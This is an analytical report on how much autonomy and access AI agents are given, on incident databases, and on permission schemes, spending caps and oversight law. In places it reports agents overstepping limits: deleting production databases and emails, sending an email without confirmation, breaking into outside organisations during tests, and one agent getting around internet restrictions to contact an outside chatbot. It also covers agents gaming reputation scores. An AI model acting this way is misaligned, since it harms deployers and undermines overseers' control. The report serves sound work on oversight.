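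A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no bad consequences, and a 10 means it could do substantial harm. Autonomy scores are low when the agent appears to follow explicit instructions and high when it appears to operate independently. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy.

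Most groups had low risk scores, and Anthropic calls the region where risk and autonomy scores are both high "sparsely populated but not empty". This doesn't show that people give agents less autonomy when the stakes are high. If 5% of groups were risky and 20% were highly autonomous, only 1% would be both, even if nobody considered risk when deciding how much autonomy to allow. In that case, the share would have to be below 1% to be evidence of caution.

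Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 calls in the sample, and agents make many calls per session. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-call sessions would include at least one. The true share is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. Claude also had to guess from the context of a single call, and whether an action can be undone often depends on backups that the call doesn't mention.

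A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. The researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that it sometimes identified a person when nobody was involved, but was nearly always right when it identified no one. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. But a customer's staff might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. The share of calls without a person was therefore two and a half times as high on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who allow more independence. But complex tasks don't always have higher stakes, since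 a single-line edit can take down a payment system, while a faulty compiler on a test machine does no harm. Still, long tasks get less oversight, and some of them will have high stakes.

The sample has other weaknesses. It covers one provider, and a model assigned all the scores without anyone at Anthropic reading most of the underlying data. Each call appears in isolation, so a harmless-looking step in a dangerous sequence would get a low score. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, which could hide rare and dangerous uses.

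Some of the riskiest actions may not have been real. The highest risk score among the published examples, 6.0, was for building hidden backdoors that steal credentials, but Anthropic believes many calls of this kind were security tests. Groups of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone executed the trades, and 2.2 seems low if they involved real money.

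The study's main limitation here is that it scores what could go wrong without counting the actions that did, so it can't show how often risky calls fail or whether they fail more often than safe ones. It also covers a single period, from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic wrote that its method could show whether use was moving towards riskier and more autonomous tasks, and that it planned to extend the analysis, but it doesn't appear to have published a second round. Its later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions does track changes over time, but in the kind and estimated value of the work.

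### Counting incidents without counting uses

Public incident databases cover failures over several years. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, found that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024.

Such a rise in reported incidents has at least three possible causes, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Journalists may be reporting a larger share of incidents, people may be using AI more, or each use may have become more harmful. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news reports, so they are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events covered in English.

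Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these causes by estimating harm and use independently. Their worked example concerns chatbots rather than agents. They used figures from OpenAI and estimates of web traffic to work out how many conversations about suicide or self-harm in the United States ended with the chatbot encouraging it or failing to discourage it. By their estimate, this number rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations about suicide or self-harm grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to 33%.

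These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. Allowing for the uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% weight to their conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, 10% to both having risen, and the rest to no clear answer.

Their attempt to answer the same question from the databases went much worse. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases of harm, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all of the increase in cases came from two entries that described general patterns, one of them an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Anyone counting entries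 would have mistaken a change in press coverage for a large change in harm.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that incident reports can lag events by days or months, which makes the latest period look safer than it was. It proposes a model that corrects for this delay and uses Google search trends to account for changes in public attention.

### Are reported incidents becoming more severe?

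The databases would still be useful if their mix of mild and severe cases changed in a way that reporting couldn't explain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to score the harm in entries from the AI Incident Database, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The initiative reports that the number of entries with moderate or high scores in several categories of harm has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. All reports grew by about half in that year, so the share of these more serious cases rose by up to a third.

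This is weaker evidence than it seems that a larger share of failures is severe, because much of it has little to do with unreliable agents. A criminal who clones a voice to commit fraud, for example, is using a system that works. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and that the share people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period.

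Selective reporting could also produce the trend. A chatbot's silly mistake was news in 2023, but by 2026 it hardly was. If reporters stop covering minor failures while still covering disasters, the average reported incident becomes more severe even if the systems haven't changed. The same could happen with agents, since the first deleted database got more attention than later ones will.

The scores are uncertain. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, a 2025 paper on incident reporting, warned that manual ratings of harm vary with the rater's background and biases. A model at least applies the same procedure to every incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that its tool agrees with the consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the Initiative also says in *How is AI harming us?*, which covers 1,600 incidents, that the project has not completed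 a systematic validation and that users should treat the trends as indicative only.

No study from 2026 appears to have rated a large set of agent incidents by how much harm each one did. The closest is a collection of 695 incidents by Wang and colleagues, who classed 242 as high autonomy and 453 as low, based on how much the system did on its own. In 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, compared with 1% of the low-autonomy ones. Nobody could effectively repair the result in 8% of the high-autonomy incidents and 5% of the low-autonomy ones. Unnoticed errors were less common at high autonomy (16% against 25%).

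This suggests that people have less time to react to autonomous failures, which would tend to make those failures worse. But the low-autonomy group consists largely of chatbot failures, such as false statements, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of product. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences. They also checked 280 entries that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which implies that they missed about a quarter of the relevant incidents in the two databases they searched.

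Rating these incidents by severity would be hard because press accounts often appear before anyone knows whether the data can be recovered. The collection records that Summer Yue's agent "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails, though she could probably have restored most of them from the trash.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of different kinds of agent failure, but the ratings are illustrative and based on its authors' judgement. One of the four criteria is how autonomous the agent was when it failed, so using the ratings to show that autonomous agents fail more severely would be circular.

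Scales designed for society as a whole can be too coarse for a single company. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk was likely to be by 2030. On their scale, "substantial" harm begins at one casualty or $1 million in losses. Alexey Grigorev's lost course records would fall below that threshold, as would most coding accidents, so the scale couldn't be used to detect a shift from trivial mistakes to ruinous ones within a small company. The experts named finance among the most vulnerable sectors for most of the risks, but their answers are forecasts and cover misuse and competition between developers as well as failing agents.

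Controlled tests avoid the problem of selective reporting. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often agents broke rules separately from how severe the breaches were. In their customer-service test, the newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious breaches were rare. These results give no sign that better models make fewer harmless mistakes but just as many dangerous ones, although the test was too small to rule this out. The test also gave every model the same tasks. In real use, a deployer who sees fewer breaches may move the agent to more dangerous work, and a test with fixed tasks can't detect that.

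### Do people hold back when the stakes are high?

Severe failures will stay rare if deployers keep agents away from dangerous work or check it more closely. Some do, including Chad Kunsman and the Utah officials. To find out which features of a task make people cautious, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

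| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Trust | Wants the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
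| Choose the right file to submit for a grade | Moderate | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask first far more on the email task than on any other, and all 20 objected that it had sent the message without a preview or confirmation. One had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused. Most considered the email adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user regrets an action the agent took without permission, even though the agent did it well.

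The task with the highest stakes, a graded submission, caused no such reaction. Students' desire for the agent to ask first was slightly weaker there than when it searched a folder for a deadline. The researchers conclude that stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust, and that irreversibility together with visibility to outsiders probably does. But irreversibility is a doubtful explanation, since they class the graded submission as irreversible too. A simpler explanation may be that the agent sent the email itself but only recommended which file to submit, so the student could look at the file before anything happened.

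If so, people are most cautious when an agent acts on the outside world. Evan Magnussen made the same distinction at Garner Health when he configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Such caution protects against some severe failures but not against bad advice on an important matter. The students rated how much they wanted to check the result by hand at 3.35 for the graded submission and 3.45 for the tuition deadline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their written comments on the submission, though, students often said they would double-check it themselves.

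The study is small. All the students did the tasks in the same order, so surprise at the agent's first unprompted action may have contributed to their reaction. They also rated the email as the least successful of the five results (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), which could explain part of the drop in trust. The email went to a test account, and the researchers think real consequences would have made the students even more cautious.

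The students gave opinions but didn't set permissions, which matters more for whether failures are concentrated where they do most harm. None had used OpenClaw or a similar agent before. Nine of the 20 said they would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many daily ones. Yue was also cautious at the start, but nobody checked whether the students kept to their plans after a few months without trouble.

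### How the three claims stand

A larger share of agent failures is plausibly now severe, but this is unproven. Reported AI incidents have shifted towards more serious harm, but that shift includes deliberate misuse and may partly reflect what reporters find interesting. The one controlled comparison shows mostly mild breaches. The strongest reason to believe the claim is indirect. If deployers give better agents riskier work while routine errors disappear, severe failures should make up a larger share of those that remain.

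Severe failures probably cause most of the harm from agents, because deleting one production database can do more damage than thousands of bad edits that each take a minute to reverse. But that would have been just as true of weaker agents. Showing that severe failures account for a growing share of the harm would also require data on the harm from minor ones, which nobody collects. Journalists rarely report small losses, so in any database of news stories severe failures will seem to cause nearly all the harm.

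The total number of severe failures has very probably risen since 2023, when few agents could change live systems. Growth in use would cause this even if people supervised agents as carefully as before. It is unknown whether severe failures have grown faster or slower than high-stakes use, or whether they are still increasing. Auto mode had a lower rate of serious harm in flagged coding sessions, but that finding compares two settings in the same two months, so it doesn't show change over time.

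To settle this question, a group of deployers would need to record how many tasks their agents did at each level of stakes, and how many failures of each severity followed. The same deployers would have to do this in at least two periods, so that a change in customers isn't mistaken for a change in the agents' behavior. They would need to assign the stakes before each task starts, because otherwise people will label a task high-stakes only after it goes wrong. They would also need to audit a random sample of apparently successful tasks, since the number of noticed failures falls when people stop looking. For each failure, they should record both the lasting loss and the loss that would have followed without a lucky backup.

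With those records, each claim becomes a calculation:

| Claim | What to compare between periods |
| --- | --- |
| A larger share of failures is severe | Severe failures divided by all failures |
| Severe failures cause more of the harm | Cost of severe failures divided by cost of all failures |
| Severe failures are growing in absolute terms | Number and total cost of severe failures |

The number of high-stakes tasks would then show whether any growth came from more use or from a higher failure rate.

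Such a study would have to be large. Suppose an agent fails severely on one high-stakes task in 10,000, and the rate then halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with a standard statistical test, deployers would need roughly 490,000 high-stakes tasks in each period, with about 49 severe failures in the first and 25 in the second. Few deployers have that many tasks. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI handles enough traffic, but it can see individual calls more easily than their consequences, so it would need its customers to report the outcomes.

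## What could keep permissions from outrunning the evidence?

Deployers have to set permissions long before anyone has observed hundreds of thousands of high-stakes tasks. They can give an agent more freedom as its successes add up, but then they have to estimate how often it will fail. They can instead limit how much the agent could destroy, whatever its record, which only requires knowing what it can reach.

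### Granting autonomy in steps

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
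| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its abilities and tools. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy and very little access.

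One proposal is that an outside body, such as a government institute, should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher, and the outside body would run its own tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer who gave the agent a new database tool would have to renew the certificate. A deployer could learn from the certificate how much the agent involves its user, but not whether the agent is safe.

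*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that an agent's permissions depend on the stakes as well as its record. An agent could earn standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, for example with a reputation score above some threshold. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, it would get access only when a task required it, with a person's approval where appropriate, and lose that access when the task ended. This limits what attackers can do if they trick an agent that holds valid credentials.

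The same proposal includes "graduated authority", which subjects agents with little reputation to spending caps and mandatory oversight but lets those with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. This would remove the caps just when a deployer is most confident. If the reputation proved misleading, only the stricter rules for high-stakes access would limit the loss, and they don't apply unless the deployer has recognised the task as high-stakes.

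### Does each step require the right evidence?

Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent to find its level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. The procedure doesn't link the pass mark to the stakes. An agent that completed all 369 computer tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark they mention, without help would count as Level 5, yet by the rule of three its failure rate could still be 0.8%. That rate may be acceptable for sorting files but is far too high for changing a production database.

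Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with signed credentials for particular skills. But even an agent that isn't gaming its reputation can have a record of mostly easy tasks, because deployers usually start agents on easy work, as Summer Yue did. A credential helps only if it is narrow enough. An agent could earn a credential for renewing prescriptions mostly by renewing vitamin C and stool softeners, and that credential could still cover blood thinners.

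If a deployer requires the same amount of evidence before each increase in an agent's permissions, the expected loss can grow with the stakes. Suppose the deployer raises the largest possible loss per task from $100 to $1,000, then to $10,000 and $100,000, and requires 300 tasks without a failure before each increase. Each time, the record shows that the failure rate is probably below 1%. The upper bound on the expected loss per task is therefore $10 after the first increase, $100 after the second and $1,000 after the third. To keep the bound at $10, the deployer would need 3,000 tasks without a failure before the second increase and 30,000 before the third.

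Official guidance recommends widening agents' permissions in steps but doesn't say how much evidence each step needs. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases, so that risk stays low until operators and users are more familiar with the agent's limitations. But people also become familiar with an agent over weeks of smooth work, which can make them complacent before they have seen how it fails. The agencies want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from taking on riskier work by itself, but these wouldn't stop a deployer from assigning it that work.

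Some companies set stricter requirements for agents with wider permissions, though these concern design and review more than track record. In the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the pharmaceutical company MSD describes sorting agents into five levels by what they can do, what data they see and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those at the middle levels get an impact assessment. Before enabling the higher levels, MSD is building software to enforce its policies while agents run. The published account doesn't mention a failure rate that agents must stay below.

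### Do steps restrain deployers?

Defining levels of permission in advance can make it seem that an agent ought to move up them, and that a good month is a reason to grant the next one. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office software, illustrates this in another of IMDA's case studies. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and for another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, such as production deployments and security changes. Dayos says it will reconsider that limit as safeguards improve and are proven in real use.

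The ban holds for now, and Dayos has at least named conditions for lifting it. The lowest tier may be the weaker part of the scheme. It includes password resets and access requests, which Dayos classes as fully reversible, and someone audits a sample of them every two weeks. Yet an impostor who obtained a reset could copy confidential files long before the audit, and changing the password again wouldn't undo the copying.

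Without formal permission levels, a deployer may go directly from requiring approval for every action to requiring it for none. In Utah, where the state decides when doctors may review fewer prescription renewals, Doctronic's system was still in its first phase after seven months. This suggests that formal levels can hold an agent back, at least when someone other than the vendor controls the next step, but one pilot is little evidence and slow uptake might explain the delay. Nobody appears to have compared deployers who use formal levels with similar ones who don't, so it is unknown whether the levels slow the expansion of permissions overall or make it routine.

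### Limiting the possible loss

A deployer can limit the possible loss by identifying the worst thing the agent's access would allow, then making it impossible or at least less damaging. IMDA recommends enforcing such limits in software instead of relying on instructions to the agent.

The database failures of 2025 and 2026 show what such limits can do. A narrow credential allows only the operations a job requires. If the token at PocketOS had worked only for web domains, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the company's data. Separate test and production systems, which Replit introduced after Jason Lemkin's loss, keep an agent's experiments away from live records. A delay before deletion, such as Railway's 48 hours, gives people time to cancel it if they notice. An independent backup is one that the agent's credentials can't reach. Alexey Grigorev's automatic backups weren't independent,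 because the command that deleted his database deleted them too.

When an agent handles money, a spending cap can serve the same purpose. In an invented example, a shop lets an agent issue refunds from an account that holds $400,000. On an ordinary day, the agent pays 100 customers an average of $30 each, and the shop believes one refund in 1,000 is wrong. The shop then moves the agent to a separate account. Each morning, after staff have compared the previous day's refunds with the returned goods, the shop puts no more than $5,000 in that account. The agent can't add money itself.

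| What happens | Loss in a day without the cap | Loss in a day with the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One refund in 1,000 is wrong, as expected | $3 | $3 |
| One refund in 20 is wrong | $150 | $150 |
| A fraudster finds a message that makes the agent pay any amount | Up to $400,000 | Up to $5,000 |

The cap limits the shop's loss to $5,000 before the morning check, however wrong the shop is about the failure rate. It doesn't improve the agent, and it has no effect on small errors. The morning check is essential because if staff approve the top-up without looking, the fraudster can take another $5,000 every day, or $35,000 in a week.

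The limit also has to cover all the agents together. If the shop ran 20 copies, each with a daily limit of $5,000, a message that fooled one would probably fool the others, and the shop could lose $100,000 in a day.

### What a cap costs

Suppose that on ten days a year, after a big sale or a product recall, genuine refunds reach $12,000. The agent runs out of money, and staff have to issue the remaining $7,000, which is about 233 refunds. At six minutes per refund and $30 an hour, the staff time costs about $700 a day, or $7,000 a year. Customers also wait longer on those days, when the agent would have been most useful.

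The cap costs the shop $7,000 a year and avoids up to $395,000 of the loss from an attack that empties the main account. It is worth having if such an attack is likely to happen more often than about once in 56 years. The shop still has to judge that risk, but a rough estimate is enough. It could also put $12,000 in the capped account on busy mornings and accept a larger possible loss for that day, though the danger is that $12,000 becomes the usual amount because nothing went wrong.

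Other limits also make agents less useful. With narrow credentials, people have to work out in advance what access each job needs, and the agent stops if they grant too little. An agent confined to a test system can't repair a live one at 3 a.m. A two-day delay on deletions is a nuisance for a customer who wants their data deleted at once, and keeping sensitive data longer is itself a risk.

Some losses are hard to cap. A deployer can limit how many emails an agent sends, but one email may be enough to leak a secret. Limiting a medical pilot to 250 patients caps how many people a bad system can injure, but not how badly it injures them. In these cases, it still matters how often the system fails and whether someone can catch an error before it takes effect.

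A deployer can use a cap to limit losses while the agent builds a record. But a record built under a $5,000 limit may be a poor guide to how the agent would do with $400,000. Fraudsters have less reason to attack a small account, so some of the agent's good results may come from the cap.

### The case against full autonomy

Caps leave open whether people should ever give up control entirely. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that they shouldn't. They collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how increasing autonomy would affect different values. They concluded that autonomy benefits some values, including efficiency, but that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow as users give up more control. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and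 prefer agents that leave people some control.

In 1980, American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good example of human judgement preventing a disaster, but those people had independent information to check. Someone who answers an AI agent's permission prompt often sees only the command and the agent's own description of it.

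Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that capable AI could make up for human error and irrationality. Feng and colleagues accept that involving a user could make the result worse if the material were too complex for the user to understand. Anthropic's experiment provides evidence of human error, since the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If a person catches fewer errors than an automated check and sometimes introduces new ones, requiring that person's approval can do more harm than good.

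This reply is a strong argument against requiring human approval of every action, but a much weaker one against human control in general, because people can also control an agent by limiting what it can do and keeping the power to stop it. The shop's staff, for example, control the refund agent through its account even though they don't approve any refunds in advance.

The strength of this argument depends largely on what counts as full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues define it as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". But their table of levels applies the label to any system in which a model creates and executes new code, which ordinary coding agents do routinely. Their conclusion is plausible if full autonomy means having no enforced limits, because the burden of limits is often small compared with the worst loss. It is much harder to defend if the term also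 covers a coding agent in an isolated container. Their analysis also relies on reasoning about possible harms and doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause them.

### Do permissions come down after a failure?

Granting permissions in steps is safe only if agents can also lose them. The six cybersecurity agencies advise deployers to reduce an agent's autonomy and access after failures, and to use software that automatically restricts an agent when it behaves unexpectedly. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose canceling an agent's credentials immediately if its reputation drops suddenly.

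A rule for cutting an agent's permissions should not be triggered by every failure. If an agent fails at one task in 1,000 and does 1,000 tasks a month, it will have at least one failure in about 63% of months, even if nothing about it has changed. A deployer who cut its permissions each time would soon stop using the rule. It would be better to respond to severe failures and serious near misses, or to a failure rate clearly above the expected one.

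The clearest reversals of 2026 were at the companies that develop the models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

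OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced a pause in training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had decided to drop the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

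These decisions show that developers will accept delays after serious failures, even with competitors close behind. The August pauses were short, though, and another agent escaped its restrictions within weeks of OpenAI resuming. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on test results before customers had the model. But all these failures were unusually alarming, and several involved outside victims or public attention, so they are weak evidence of what a developer does after a minor failure that nobody else hears about.

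No published study appears to follow a large group of deployers after a failure to see whether they tighten permissions, and for how long. Grigorev and Amazon tightened access after their failures, while Jer Crane reported no such change at PocketOS. People who publish post-mortems may be more likely than others to change their habits.

Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that people quickly lose trust in automation after unexpected errors. But an old allow-rule stays in place after a user loses trust, and the user may have forgotten it exists. Expiring permissions end even if no one remembers them, and IMDA recommends authorisations that last only for a set time or session. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, does this only in part, according to IMDA's case study. A user's approval for editing files ends with the session, but approval for a shell command is permanent for that command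 or project. Shell commands can do more damage than edits, although CodeBuddy may ask again if a later command looks suspicious.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, to a degree that suits the system's risk, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

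These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, many coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, and having a password to a company's entire database doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk.

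Being aware of automation bias also does little to prevent it. In the flight-simulator experiments, researchers warned participants that the software would miss faults, and many still overlooked those faults. A stricter rule would require deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

Singapore's framework comes closer to this. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published at the January launch, described automation bias as over-trusting a system that has performed reliably. In the May 2026 version, IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for irreversible actions and to audit whether that approval still works. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, as it was for Claude Code's permission prompts. Organisations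 could therefore test their reviewers by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The six agencies' advice is also guidance, but it is more cautious. On its summary page, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. In the full document, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies ask organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and evaluation methods mature. The agencies don't specify how to tell when that has happened.
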